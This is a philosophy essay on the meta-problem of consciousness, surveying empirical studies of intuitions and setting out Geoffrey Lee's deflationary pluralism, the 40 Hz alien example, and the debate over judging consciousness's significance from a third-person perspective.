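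Explaining why people think there is a problem sometimes leaves the problem unsolved. Mathematicians think that the Riemann hypothesis is an unsolved problem because it is one. In other cases, the explanation shows that there was no problem to solve. In the early twentieth century, some people wondered how fairies could be living in the English village of Cottingley because they had seen photographs of them. Once we know that the fairies in the photographs were cardboard cutouts, we have no reason to ask how they lived there.

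Chalmers has developed an argument that consciousness is like the fairies, although he rejects its conclusion:

- We can correctly explain why people believe they are conscious without appealing to consciousness.
- If we can explain a belief in this way, without appealing to what it is about, the belief is not justified.
- So people are not justified in believing that they are conscious.

A physicalist who believes in experience can reject the first premise. If pain is a brain process, an explanation that mentions that process appeals to pain under another name. Similarly, someone might explain why you believe there are words on a screen by describing only the pixels, but the words would still exist, because they are made of pixels. A dualist who thinks brain processes would produce the same beliefs without experience will probably reject the second premise instead and appeal, as Chalmers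 does, to our direct acquaintance with experience.

The physicalist's reply supports a person's belief that she is in pain, because the pain helps to cause that belief, but it doesn't obviously support her belief that pain is profoundly different from every unfelt state with the same function. She has never compared the two, and it is hard to see how the size of the difference could have influenced her brain. If an unconscious duplicate is possible, it will be just as sure as she is that its state is nothing like an unfelt one. Her conviction is therefore poor evidence of a profound difference, though she might still be right.

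White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will settle which theory of consciousness is true. Each of the main positions can explain why people report being puzzled, and White thinks we cannot tell which explanation is correct. An illusionist will say that introspection misrepresents a brain state, a type-B physicalist will say that we have two concepts of one brain state, and a dualist will say that the brain produces the reports while experience makes them true.

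White's conclusion may be too pessimistic if these accounts make different predictions about the brain. For example, Kammerer's theory predicts that we use much the same assumptions to understand other people's experiences as our own, and psychologists could test this. But evidence for his psychological theory would not show that the assumptions are false. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) accepts that the intuition that experience is real is powerful. He says that, given how little we know about the brain, the rational policy is to distrust this intuition and see how far an illusionist research programme can go. This is a sensible reason to pursue the programme, but a weaker one to believe that experience is an illusion.

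### Who has the intuition

All these explanations assume that people do find consciousness especially puzzling. Philosophers often do. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers answered. About 62 per cent of those who answered the relevant question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30 per cent leaned the other way. The answers about zombies and about theories of consciousness were more divided:

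| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16%; conceivable but not possible 37%; possible 24% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%; dualism 22%; identity theory 13%; panpsychism 8%; eliminativism 5% |

More than half of the respondents therefore thought zombies were at least conceivable, but most of these denied that zombies were possible. This is roughly what we would expect if many physicalists have the intuition but resist it. The survey had no question about whether the difference between a felt and an unfelt state is one of the deepest in nature, so we can't use it to estimate how many philosophers accept the depth claim. The figure for eliminativism is also an imperfect measure of support for illusionism, because some illusionists, including Frankish, dislike the label "eliminativist" and may prefer to call themselves functionalists.

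It is less clear what people without philosophical training think. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, 2007) reports 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or about a moral judgement. The answers about capacities varied mostly along two dimensions, which the paper calls experience and agency. People rated God high on agency but low on experience, which suggests that they readily imagine a being that can think and plan without feeling much. But God and the robot differ from us in many ways besides how much they feel, so the surveys did not test intuitions about functional duplicates.

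Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about Consciousness*, tested a case closer to Block's China brain by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how natural sentences about a company sounded. Sentences in which the company wanted, intended or believed something averaged about 6, while those in which it was feeling joy, depression or pain averaged below 4. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute thoughts to a group because of how it functions, but need something more to attribute feelings to it.

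Later work has made this conclusion doubtful. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery objected that companies also behave differently from people, so the ratings might reflect differences in function. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) found that participants in Hong Kong were more willing than those in the United States to attribute feelings to groups. The reluctance that Knobe and Prinz found may therefore depend partly on culture.

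In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers about a simple robot. In one story the robot picked out a red box, and in another it received an electric shock and moved away. Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain. Non-philosophers also tended to deny that it felt pain, but they were willing to say that it saw red. This is a problem for the idea that everyone has the philosophical concept of phenomenal consciousness, since seeing red and feeling pain are its two standard examples. However, the non-philosophers may have been using "see" to mean detecting a colour, which a robot can do without experiencing anything.

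Rodrigo Díaz (2021) tested more directly whether people think consciousness poses a hard problem, and found little evidence that they generally do. If that is right, explaining the puzzlement by how everyone's introspection works predicts more of it than there is. Defenders of such an explanation can reply that most people have never thought about the question, and are puzzled only when asked to compare what they feel with what happens in their brain.

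The word "zombie" might also affect people's answers. In *Zombie Intuitions* (2021), Eugen Fischer and Sytsma found that people were less inclined to attribute experience to imagined physical copies of human beings when the copies were called "zombies" than when the same copies were called "duplicates". Fischer and Sytsma think that readers automatically associate the word with the mindless creatures in films, even when the story makes clear that it means something else. An unconscious copy may therefore seem easy to conceive of partly because of its name. The effect can't explain why philosophers who avoid the word still find consciousness puzzling, but it is a reason to describe such cases in neutral language before relying on our reactions to them.

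## The argument that a high-level physical property cannot mark a deep divide

Explaining why people believe in a deep divide between felt and unfelt states doesn't settle whether the divide exists. Lee argues against the divide more directly. He accepts that people have experiences, and asks how special experience could be if most physicalists are right about what it is. He set out the argument in a 2012 draft and later published the paper in a collection of essays on Ned Block's philosophy, with a reply from Block.

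### What deflationary pluralism claims

Most people think consciousness stands out from every other property. Lee's alternative, deflationary pluralism, is that consciousness belongs to a family of properties that work in similar ways and are about equally significant. A property might be significant because it marks a real division in nature, because it gives a being knowledge, or because it matters morally. Someone could be a pluralist about one of these kinds of significance and not the others. Lee's arguments are mainly about divisions in nature.

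He argues only that pluralism is plausible if reductive physicalism is true, meaning that consciousness and its particular forms, such as pain, have complex real definitions in non-psychological terms. Dualists, panpsychists and Russellian monists can ignore the argument because they think that something about experience is fundamental. Anyone who accepts Pautz's suggestion that the physical facts might ground an irreducible kind of experience can ignore it too.

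Pluralism is easy to confuse with more extreme views. Strong illusionists also deny a deep line between conscious beings and everything else, but only because they think nothing is phenomenally conscious. Lee sets this view aside and expects most philosophers to do the same. He also rejects expressivism, the view that calling a creature conscious only expresses an attitude towards it. We think consciousness gives a creature a special moral status, but calling a crab conscious seems to describe the crab as well as evaluate it.

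Another view is that conscious beings have nothing important in common. Block takes seriously the possibility that Commander Data, an android who matches us only in common-sense psychology, is conscious even though he shares no natural property with us that makes him so. Consciousness would then be a mixed category like jade, which is two different minerals. Lee finds this implausible for two reasons. If we discovered that consciousness was like this, the choice between calling it a mixed category and saying it does not exist might be only verbal. Words also tend to refer to unified kinds unless people use them in a way that rules this out, and nothing in our use of "conscious" forces us to include Data.

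A pluralist can therefore agree that consciousness is real and unified and has important effects. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought it obvious that consciousness has such effects, since without it we would be blind and bump into things. Lee says this may be fair but does not answer the more interesting question of whether an unconscious creature could have some other state with the same effects.

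Pluralism is also independent of the explanatory gap. Someone might think we will never understand why a certain brain process is pain, and still think that pain is no more special than other things brains might do, except that it puzzles us.

### Three kinds of rival property

Lee calls a property *consciousness-like* if its functional role is similar to that of consciousness in human beings. Likewise, a state is pain-like if its functional role is similar to that of human pain. He calls a being *quasi-conscious* if it has a consciousness-like property that is as significant as consciousness. Conscious people are quasi-conscious, since consciousness itself trivially meets this definition. On the common-sense view, only conscious beings could be quasi-conscious. Pluralists think a being could be quasi-conscious without being conscious, but they disagree about which consciousness-like properties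 would be enough.

Suppose lobsters are conscious, but only barely. Lee imagines a community whose word "conscious" works almost exactly like ours but does not apply to lobsters. Both communities agree that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if they feel conscious pain. Given what we mean by "conscious", we have to conclude that boiling them is wrong, but the other community does not. Most people would say that the other community has overlooked an important similarity between lobsters and us. A pluralist may reply that its concept picks out a property just as significant as ours does. Lee expects most physicalists to accept this on reflection, because it is hard to see how a property that barely differs from consciousness could be much less significant. Pautz's small difference principle expresses a similar idea, but he uses it to argue against physicalism.

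**Properties at other levels.** A human brain has many functional properties, some more abstract than others. Ian Phillips (2020), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block’s Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, sorts Block's imaginary cases by how much their inhabitants share with us, which gives a convenient list of levels:

| Level | What a duplicate at this level shares with us | Block's example |
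|---|---|---|
| Common-sense psychology | The causes and effects that everyone associates with beliefs, desires and pains | Commander Data |
| Scientific psychology | Everything that a complete psychological theory would say about us | The China brain, if it copied our minds in that much detail |
| Neurobiology | The workings of nerve cells | A person whose body consists largely of tiny alien spacecraft that behave like ordinary matter |

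An ordinary person has the relevant property at each level. If consciousness is one of these properties, a pluralist will say that at least some of the others are just as significant, so the level at which consciousness is found would not be special.

An alien might have the same functional architecture as we do but realise it in a completely different way. A pluralist who thinks this possibility is enough to make her case can accept that consciousness stands out among the properties found in human beings, as long as she adds that a different property could stand out just as much in the alien. Consciousness would then stand out in humans but not in the universe as a whole.

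### The 40 Hz example

To illustrate this last possibility, Lee supposes that human consciousness is a special kind of neural firing, synchronised across the brain at about 40 cycles a second, that brings together information from different cognitive systems. When a woman sees a dog, hears it growl and remembers that a similar dog once bit her, the synchronised firing would combine this information so that she could use all of it at once. Lee offers this only as an example of what a physicalist theory might look like, not as the correct theory of consciousness.

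Now imagine an alien with nothing like neurons. It has separate systems for processing what it sees and hears. A selective mechanism passes some of the results into a short-term store, from which they may enter long-term memory or help the alien decide what to do. If it met the dog, it would combine the same kinds of information and back away, as the woman does. But nothing in it fires in synchrony, at 40 Hz or any other rate.

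The woman and the alien share an architecture, and both integrate information. They differ in what they are made of and in how they integrate information. On the theory we are assuming, consciousness is the synchronised firing, so the alien is not conscious.

On the common-sense view, everything is dark inside the alien because it is not conscious, so its knowledge of the world is much poorer than ours and it lacks the moral status of a human being. Lee thinks nothing in the description of the two creatures supports this. The alien lacks one way of integrating information but has another that may be just as interesting. If someone had described both mechanisms to us without saying which was consciousness, we would have had no reason to suspect that either marked one of the deepest divisions in nature.

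A pluralist need not think that all quasi-conscious beings share an architecture or any other natural property. Lee compares being quasi-conscious to having a fundamental property. An object can have a fundamental property because it has mass or because it has charge, and mass and charge need not have anything else in common. Pluralism also does not imply that everything is quasi-conscious. A thermostat has no state that works much like consciousness, so a pluralist can think the thermostat differs greatly from both the woman and the alien.

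The example can seem unfair because describing consciousness as a pattern of firing makes it sound unimpressive. If Papineau is right, any neural description of pain will sound as if it leaves out the pain. But a reductive physicalist can't object that the description omits something that would make the woman's state special. The physicalist can only reply that the special feature is in the firing and that we fail to appreciate it when we think of it as firing. Lee's main argument aims to rule out this reply.

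### The master argument

Lee's argument has six steps:

1. If reductive physicalism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. If consciousness is a complex physical property, it has a hidden nature that we can't discover by introspection.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, perhaps together with the physical facts about its surroundings.
4. So if reductive physicalism is true, we can judge the significance of consciousness better by studying it from outside than by reflecting on our own experience.
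5. From outside, some other consciousness-like properties seem just as significant as consciousness.
6. So if reductive physicalism is true, we have reason to accept deflationary pluralism, even though it conflicts with our intuitions.

Lee words the fifth step in terms of quasi-consciousness, which he has defined as being as significant as consciousness, so the step sounds true by definition. The substantive claim is that some other consciousness-like properties would look as significant as consciousness to someone who understood them all.

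To illustrate the fifth step, Lee imagines an extremely intelligent scientist who has no experiences and never introspects, but knows everything about how we and the 40 Hz alien work. Lee thinks the scientist would probably not conclude that humans have something uniquely special that the alien lacks. He also infers from the second step that if the scientist knows which complex property our word "consciousness" refers to and we don't, then a being with no experience knows better than we do what experience is.

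Physicalists who want to keep the depth claim can resist the argument at different steps. The first step only states reductive physicalism, so rejecting it means adopting another kind of physicalism. They might say that the physical facts determine everything about experience, but that experience can't be defined in physical terms. This allows a deep divide, but they then have to explain why the physical facts determine anything about a property so different from physical ones.

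Analytic functionalists, who are type-A physicalists, will deny the second step, because they think that anyone who understands the word "pain" already knows what pain is. Denying it does little to defend the depth claim, because a scientist without experiences could also understand the word. An analytic functionalist would do better to object to the fifth step and say that any alien with states that play the right functional roles is conscious.

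Someone could reject the third step by holding that the significance of a high-level property is a further fact that its definition does not settle. Two properties could then have very similar definitions while one was much more significant. Lee argues against this view when he discusses naturalness.

Type-B physicalists are most likely to object to the fourth step. They already think that someone could know all the physical facts and still be unable to work out what pain feels like, so they may say the same about how significant pain is. Block probably objects here too, since his reply to Lee is titled "Geoff Lee's Hegemony of the Third Person". *Aliens versus Materialists (Part II)* describes a stronger objection from antimaterialists, that alien scientists with an impressive theory of cats' brains might not even know that cats have experiences.

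A physicalist who accepts the first four steps can still look for some respect in which consciousness would stand out to the scientist. Lee discusses naturalness to show that there probably isn't one.

### Why no high-level property would stand out

Some philosophers, following Nelson Goodman, think that no way of grouping things is more natural than any other apart from our interests. Lee finds this incredible, because it implies that two electrons are objectively no more alike than an electron and a banana. He assumes that some properties really are more natural than others, and argues as follows:

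- If naturalness is ever a basic fact about a property, it is all-or-nothing, and only fundamental properties have it.
- High-level properties can be more or less natural, but only in a derivative sense.
- The best way to understand this derivative naturalness is as the power to explain things causally.
- Someone who knew the fundamental physical facts could work out how much each high-level property explains.
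- That person would not find that consciousness explains more than other consciousness-like properties do.

The main alternative to the first claim is that naturalness is a basic feature that comes in degrees, with fundamental properties at the top. Consciousness could then be near the top whatever its definition. Lee objects that this view fits badly with the spirit of reductive physicalism and would make naturalness very hard to know about. If a scientist who knew every physical fact couldn't see how natural a property was, it is not clear how we could. Natural properties are also supposed to be good for explaining things, and high-level patterns of cause and effect surely depend on what happens at the fundamental level. Finally, a basic scale would presumably be exact, but it is hard to believe there is an exact fact about whether being a labrador is more natural than being a rhododendron.

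The point about knowledge seems the most damaging to the intuition of a big difference. Even if consciousness had a basic kind of naturalness that its physical definition did not reveal, our conviction that it is special would be evidence of this only if the naturalness helped to produce the conviction. A reductive physicalist has no obvious way to explain how it could.

David Lewis proposed that a high-level property is more natural the shorter its definition in fundamental terms. Many philosophers reject this because an ordinary property, such as being a tree, might have an immensely long definition while some bizarre property has a short one. Lewis's proposal would not make consciousness count as very natural either, since its physical definition would presumably be very long. Lee prefers to measure naturalness by explanatory power, since we call some high-level properties natural mainly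 because they help us explain things. He admits that nobody knows exactly how to define naturalness in this way.

Lee then has to show that consciousness doesn't explain much more than its rivals. He assumes, as Block and many others do, that psychologists explain what the mind does by analysing it into functions, and that they can do this at many levels of detail. An abstract description gives the general plan of a system, which many creatures might share. Adding detail explains more about how each creature works but makes the description apply to fewer of them. For example, a theory on which perception feeds a limited short-term store might apply to people and to many imaginable machines. A theory about particular neurotransmitters would not apply to the machines, but it might explain why a certain drug makes people forgetful. Lee doubts that there is any fact about how to weigh generality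 against detail, so he doubts that any one level would explain much more than the others.

If an alien's way of integrating information explains its behaviour about as well as synchronised firing explains ours, the two don't differ much in explanatory power.

Phillips raises a related problem for Block, who thinks consciousness probably depends on biology. We are conscious and have brains, but we are also made of elementary particles and process information, so Phillips asks why our own case should point to the biological level rather than one of the others. He suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory consistent with the evidence, which would favour a psychological theory over a biological one. This might give us a way to choose between levels, but his suggestion concerns which theory of consciousness to believe. It doesn't imply that the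 more general property explains more about any particular creature or marks a deeper division.

Empirical discoveries could still upset Lee's conclusion. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to the same volume cites a passage from Dennett that Block uses to support his biological theory. Dennett says neuroscientists have repeatedly found that details they hoped to ignore matter, such as the geometry of the brain's connections and the fine timing of its activity. This makes it less likely that an abstract description could explain everything worth explaining. But it does not show that the detailed level stands out, since a neuroscientist who knew the details would still want to know what they did overall. Lee acknowledges that a satisfactory answer would require a complete account of what happens in the brain during conscious experience, which nobody has.

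In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, Schwitzgebel says that one obvious property stands out when we think about examples of conscious states. This may be true of how we learn the word "conscious". Lee's pluralist could agree and add that this is a fact about us. Quasi-conscious aliens who thought about examples of their own states would presumably notice a different property.

Pluralism also makes part of the mind-body problem easier. Any physical property that might be consciousness has many close neighbours, and it seems arbitrary that this one should be so important when its neighbours are not important at all. Lee thinks this mismatch is one reason physicalism seems hard to believe. A pluralist can deny the mismatch, because on their view consciousness is no more special than its neighbours. This would not close the explanatory gap, since we could still imagine the physical property without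 any experience.

### Whether the intuition is about explanation

Lee admits in a note that explanatory power isn't what he had in mind when he thought of consciousness as significant, and that experience might have that significance even if it had no effects at all. This weakens the argument, because the claim that consciousness explains no more than its rivals may not contradict common sense.

Lee's defence is that explanatory power may be the only measure on which a high-level property could count as especially natural. If so, anyone defending common sense has to use that measure, even if she originally meant something else. This is a reasonable challenge, but it makes the argument depend on ruling out every other measure. A physicalist might say, for example, that felt states resemble one another in how they feel, and that unfelt states don't share this resemblance. Lee would presumably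 answer that for a reductive physicalist this resemblance must itself consist in something physical, and would ask why it goes deeper than the physical resemblance between the woman and the alien. The physicalist has not lost the argument at that point, but she still has to explain what makes the difference deep.

Measuring naturalness by explanatory power is also open to doubt because how much a property explains depends on what we want to explain. Synchronised firing might be very good at explaining why people describe their feelings as they do, but useless for explaining why they fall when they trip. If nothing is objectively more worth explaining than anything else, there may be no objective fact about which properties explain most. Lee mentions this worry without answering it, and says it threatens to show that no high-level property is more natural than any other. That result would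 do little to support the view that consciousness is one of the deepest features of reality.

Phillips suggests a way to separate importance from science. Being conscious might be like being witty, garish or virtuous, which are real properties but not the kind that scientists study. Nobody would think less of a witty remark because wit plays no part in neuroscience. Someone who thought of consciousness this way could accept everything Lee says about explanation and still value experience as much as before. But she would have given up the depth claim, because Strawson was talking about the most important line for a *theory* of reality, and few people think that the line between witty and dull remarks could be that important to such a theory.

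### Whether consciousness makes beliefs rational

Lee gives the fullest treatment to the objection that consciousness has a special role in explaining rational behaviour. We can explain why a man's arm moved by describing his nerves and muscles. We can also say that he picked up an umbrella because he believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. The second explanation seems both to give a cause and to show that his action was reasonable. If only conscious beings can act reasonably or unreasonably, this distinctive kind of explanation would require consciousness, and the scientist comparing us with the alien would have overlooked something important.

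There is some reason to think that rationality requires consciousness. Vision scientists say that early stages of visual processing represent edges and movements, but nobody criticises those stages for being irrational. One explanation, which the philosopher Declan Smithies defends, is that these stages are too far removed from consciousness for rational standards to apply.

Lee replies that if we cite a belief only to give information about an action's causes, the alien's states can play the same part as ours, and so can many unconscious states in our own brains. The objection therefore needs the stronger idea that such explanations also justify. Lee then asks why an unconscious alien couldn't have justified beliefs.

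The alien's beliefs about its surroundings could be as reliable as ours. Some philosophers think a justified belief must also be related in the right way to a person's other inner states, and the alien's beliefs might meet this condition too, because its internal structure is similar to ours. Anyone who still denies that its beliefs are justified will probably have to say that justification requires consciousness itself.

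Lee suspects that people who insist on this are generalising from the human case. If a woman didn't consciously see the blue cup in front of her, she would usually have no justification for believing it was there. This shows at most that humans need conscious experience to be justified in such beliefs. It doesn't show that other beings need it, just as the fact that people need lungs to get oxygen doesn't show that fish do.

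Lee also argues that people usually think consciousness is epistemically special because they think it is a very different kind of natural phenomenon from anything in a zombie. If there is no deep natural difference, they lose this reason. This reply is less convincing here than it would be elsewhere, because Lee's evidence that there is no deep natural difference is that conscious and quasi-conscious states explain equally much. The objection is that conscious states explain more, since only they can explain why an action was reasonable. Lee needs another argument that there is no deep natural difference before he can use that claim to answer the objection.

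Pautz's case of Mary on Black-and-White Earth shows how strong the opposing intuition can be, since it seems absurd that the hidden red, which she isn't conscious of, could give her reasons for belief. However, Mary can't think about the red or use information about it as she can with the black, whereas Lee's alien can use all the information it integrates. Someone could therefore agree with Pautz about Mary and still think the alien's beliefs are justified.

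If Lee is right about the alien, Chalmers's argument against the phenomenal concept strategy is also weaker, because it assumes that a zombie would know less about itself than we do. Lee says only that this needs more discussion, since Chalmers has tried to address the problem.

### The reply that the aliens are conscious

Functionalists can reject Lee's examples. They will say that if the 40 Hz alien has the right organisation, then it is conscious, and synchronised firing is only how humans happen to achieve this. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel says that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept that different types of physical system could be conscious. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), Schwitzgebel and Pober use Copernican reasoning to defend the default assumption that aliens are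 conscious if they seem behaviourally sophisticated, as Lee's alien might.

Lee uses "superficialism" for the view that a superficial functional organisation is enough for consciousness. Superficialists hope to show that every quasi-conscious being is conscious, which would leave pluralism without examples. Lee answers by comparing Commander Data with a human baby.

Brian McLaughlin pointed out that we are instinctively confident that babies are conscious, although they don't have the organisation that common sense attributes to adults. Babies don't form plans, weigh evidence or act on complicated beliefs. Data does all of this, but he lacks the biology that babies share with adults. If a baby and Data are both quasi-conscious, a superficialist who wants to say that both are conscious has to find a natural property that they share and that is enough for consciousness. Lee thinks this property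 might have to be so abstract that a bumblebee or even a smartphone would have it too.

The superficialist would then face an unpleasant choice. She could accept that smartphones are conscious, but it is doubtful that something so common and abstract is very significant. Or she could deny that the baby or Data is conscious, which would give the pluralist an example. Lee finds it more attractive to say that the baby and Data each resemble an adult in a different way. Perhaps only one of them is conscious, but the other has something equally significant.

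This argument shows only that superficialism could have strange consequences, because Lee says only that the baby and Data *might* have nothing less abstract in common. A functionalist could look for similarities between particular states instead of whole minds. Injury might put both the baby and Data into a state that holds their attention, makes them cry out and teaches them to avoid the cause. A smartphone has no such state, so this role is more demanding than Lee fears. It would give the functionalist a starting point, though it may not be enough for pain.

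Phillips attributes a less useful reply to Sydney Shoemaker. Some people seem to be in pain even though paralysis prevents the pain from having its usual effects. Shoemaker suggests that such a person's brain could produce those effects in a normally functioning body, without any change to its internal structure. This deals well with paralysis but less well with babies, because a baby's brain would have to develop before it could do what an adult's does.

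A functionalist could also require that a system match us in its scientific psychology, rather than its common-sense psychology. Data would then not qualify, but she would have to explain why his organisation is so much less significant than ours. That question led Lee to pluralism.

Lee has a further answer that applies even if every quasi-conscious being is conscious. He thinks that an impartial observer comparing us with a superficially similar alien would probably not regard the few abstract properties we share as much more significant than the many properties that differ. Even if the functionalist is right that there is no divide between us and the alien, she still has to explain why the abstract property we share with it should mark a deep divide between us and everything else. Functionalists and pluralists reach nearly the same conclusion about the injured person and her functional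 duplicate. Both deny that there is a big difference, the functionalist because the person and her duplicate both feel pain, and the pluralist because, even if only one of them feels pain, the other is in a state just as significant.

### The parallel with personal identity

Lee models his view on Parfit's deflationary account of personal identity. Parfit thought that in some cases a person might cease to exist and yet have something just as good as survival, even though people tend to see an enormous difference between continuing to exist and ceasing to exist. Lee similarly says that a creature might lack conscious experience and yet have something just as good.

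Both views also imply that some questions are empty. Suppose a machine destroys a man's body and builds an exact copy on Mars. Parfit thought that someone who knew all of this would learn nothing important by finding out whether the man on Mars was the same person. As Lee understands it, an empty question may still have a correct answer, but we wouldn't learn from it where a significant boundary lies. So the question of whether something is conscious could be empty even if the word "conscious" weren't vague. If we knew exactly how a lobster worked, there might still be a correct answer to whether it was conscious, but we might learn little more from that answer than how our word applies.

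Pautz and Stoljar point out that Block's refusal to say whether Commander Data is conscious is awkward for him, because if consciousness probably depends on biology, Data probably has no experiences. Block has acknowledged the tension. A pluralist can worry less about the question. We may never know whether Data is conscious, but if his inner states are as significant as ours, we may already know everything important about him. Parfit's own reaction to the injured insect, however, was that such a question could not possibly be empty.

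Lee points out two differences between his view and Parfit's. Parfit was interested only in whether identity matters practically and morally, while Lee is also interested in whether consciousness marks a division in nature. And Parfit thought the psychological connections that usually accompany identity were important in its place, whereas Lee doesn't think any other property should take the place of consciousness.

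The second difference makes pluralism harder to apply than Parfit's view. Parfit could tell a man who feared the machine that someone with his memories, intentions and character would step out on Mars, and that this was what he had reason to care about all along. A pluralist can say that an unfamiliar creature might matter as much as we do even if it isn't conscious. But she can't find out whether it does by looking for one special property, because quasi-conscious beings may have no natural property in common. She has to compare each creature's states with ours and judge whether they are equally significant.

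Parfit may have accepted one view and found the other incredible because, in his examples about identity, we can know what everyone involved will experience. The man on Mars will wake up, feel the cold and remember his old life, whether or not we call him the same person. This makes it fairly easy to believe that nothing important is missing. But when we ask whether an injured insect is in pain, our uncertainty is about how it feels.

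## Whether the importance of consciousness can be judged from outside

Lee thinks that, if reductive physicalism is true, someone who knew exactly how an injured insect's nervous system worked might already know everything that matters about the insect. He relies on the claim that we can judge the importance of consciousness better by learning its physical nature than by reflecting on our own experience. So a physicalist who wants to keep the intuition of a big difference has good reason to dispute this claim.

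### The impartial observer

Lee's impartial observer is the unconscious scientist who compares us with the 40 Hz alien. Its ideas about mental states are as theoretical as our ideas about magnetism.

Lee allows us to presume that our convictions about the importance of consciousness are right until they are shown to be wrong. But he holds that once we discover which complex property consciousness is, we should hope that an impartial observer who understands that property could confirm that it is as special as we thought. If the observer could not, Lee thinks we ought to reconsider. He calls this the demand for third-person ratification.

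Lee rejects the objection that the observer can't appreciate what is special about consciousness because it has never been conscious. If consciousness is a complex physical property, the observer knows what it is and we don't. Similarly, a chemist who has never worn a diamond is better placed than a woman who adores hers to say how much diamond differs from graphite. The comparison works well for questions about what diamonds are but less well for the question of how much anything matters, and defenders of the intuition can try to exploit this.

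### Arguing from below and from above

Suppose that scientists discover that consciousness is a certain physical property, *P*. Lee describes two ways of responding:

- **Bottom-up:** *P* is not as significant as we thought consciousness was. Consciousness is *P*. So consciousness is not as significant as we thought.
- **Top-down:** Consciousness is highly significant. Consciousness is *P*. So *P* is highly significant.

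Both arguments are valid and share a premise, so we can't choose between them by logic alone. Lee notes that the philosopher Mark Johnston drew a very similar distinction in a debate with Parfit about personal identity.

Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, reconstructs that debate. In Parfit's example of the man whose copy steps out on Mars, a scanner produces the psychological continuity that a brain normally would. Parfit thought that this difference in cause does not matter in itself. He concluded that if personal identity depends on it, identity is not what matters in survival. Johnston replied that we could equally well reason in the other direction. Keeping the same brain may not be important in itself, but if we can't continue to exist without it, it is very important for that reason.

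Parfit thought we should care about the facts, not about how we describe them. Lefftz explains in *Parfit et l'insignifiance de l'identité* that if identity is only a way of describing other facts, then those other facts are what matter. So Parfit accused Johnston of treating language as more important than reality. Lefftz adds that Parfit does not seem to extend his claim about persons to ordinary objects in general. Parfit could therefore argue from below about identity and refuse to do so about an insect's pain, but he would need a reason for treating them differently.

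### The case for arguing from above

Kowalczyk points out that we seem ready to argue from above about pain. Suppose that pain turned out to be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. (Philosophers often use this example, although the identity is scientifically doubtful.) A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker because they have a coating of myelin. By itself, a coating of myelin hardly seems to matter. Yet if we learned that only C-fibre firing was pain, we would conclude that the difference between the fibres mattered after all, rather than that pain mattered less than we had thought.

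If we always argued from below, we might also have to conclude that almost everything is unimportant. Most of what we care about is large in scale, and its microscopic basis looks unimportant on its own. Someone who followed only the molecules in two people's bodies would see nothing valuable in their friendship.

Lee has a partial answer. His observer can describe things at many levels, not only the molecular one, so it could learn what the two friends do for each other. But it would also have to recognise that these things are worth doing, and it isn't clear how a being that had never enjoyed anything would come to think so.

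Johnston's own defence of common sense, which he called minimalism, also supports arguing from above. He thought ordinary practices usually don't depend on metaphysical theories, so philosophers can't undermine them just by refuting a theory. Most people who care about one another have never relied on the idea of an immaterial soul. Likewise, a father comforts his crying daughter without any theory of what pain consists in. If neuroscientists tell him that it consists in the firing of certain fibres, he still has the same reason to comfort her.

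Even Parfit seems to take the importance of pain for granted. He criticised the theory that it is rational to pursue only one's own interests, partly because its defenders had no good argument for giving rational importance to some relations and not others. Adams (1989) also rejects the theory but doubts its defenders need such an argument. If they did, Parfit would need an argument for giving pain an importance that he doesn't give to the smell of eucalyptus. He offers none, and few people would ask him for one. A defender of the top-down method can say that we are more certain that pain matters than we could be of any general principle about which properties are significant.

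The eucalyptus example also raises a problem for the appeal to an impartial observer. The observer would know that people avoid pain and barely notice the smell of eucalyptus, but concluding that pain is bad requires a further step. If the observer can't take this step, it will find nothing bad about pain or the alien's counterpart of pain. It would then rank the two states equally only because it couldn't recognize value, which would give us no reason to rank them equally ourselves.

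Lee avoids this difficulty in his detailed argument by asking the observer only how much each property explains. However, he says the master argument might support every kind of pluralism, including moral pluralism, and the observer is much less obviously qualified to judge moral importance. A physicalist could still doubt the moral importance of consciousness for other reasons, as Kammerer does when he argues that it is probably insignificant.

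### Truth and truth*

John Hawthorne objects that the bottom-up method would also deprive truth of its importance. Suppose truth is a complex relation between thoughts and the world. We could change its definition slightly to get a similar relation, truth\*, that some false thoughts have. An observer comparing the two definitions might think truth and truth\* were about equally significant. But a man who thinks his hair is on fire wants to know whether this is true. He doesn't care whether it is true\*, because it might be true\* even if his hair is not on fire.

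According to Lee, Hawthorne thinks that only people who use the concept of truth can see why truth matters more than truth\*. He concludes that we must argue from above about truth and related concepts such as belief and knowledge. Lee expects that someone could say the same about consciousness.

Lee admits that a full reply would have to take these concepts one at a time. His general reply is that if a property's definition, perhaps together with its surroundings, determines how significant the property is, then it is hard to see how knowing the definition could fail to help us judge that significance. He also finds it hard to see how insight from the inside is supposed to work.

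The first part of this reply is inconclusive, because the definitions of truth and truth\* might determine that truth matters more without making this obvious to someone who has only read them. The second part is a fair challenge, but we can know something without being able to explain how we know it. Most people are surer of truth's greater importance than of any theory about how they know it.

A more specific reply is that the man cares about truth here because he cares about fire, and the observer can see whether there is a fire. The observer can also see that people who act on true beliefs tend to get what they want, while those who act on beliefs that are only true\* sometimes pour water on their heads for no reason. Truth therefore explains success better than truth\* does, so an observer using the bottom-up method can recognise its importance. If a variant differed from truth so slightly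 that it never affected people's success, it would no longer be clear that truth mattered more.

This defence doesn't extend to consciousness. Lee's alien avoids a dangerous dog as successfully as a conscious woman does, so the observer can't point to a similar advantage in being conscious. Hawthorne's example therefore doesn't show that the bottom-up method gives the wrong result about consciousness, even if it gives the right result about truth.

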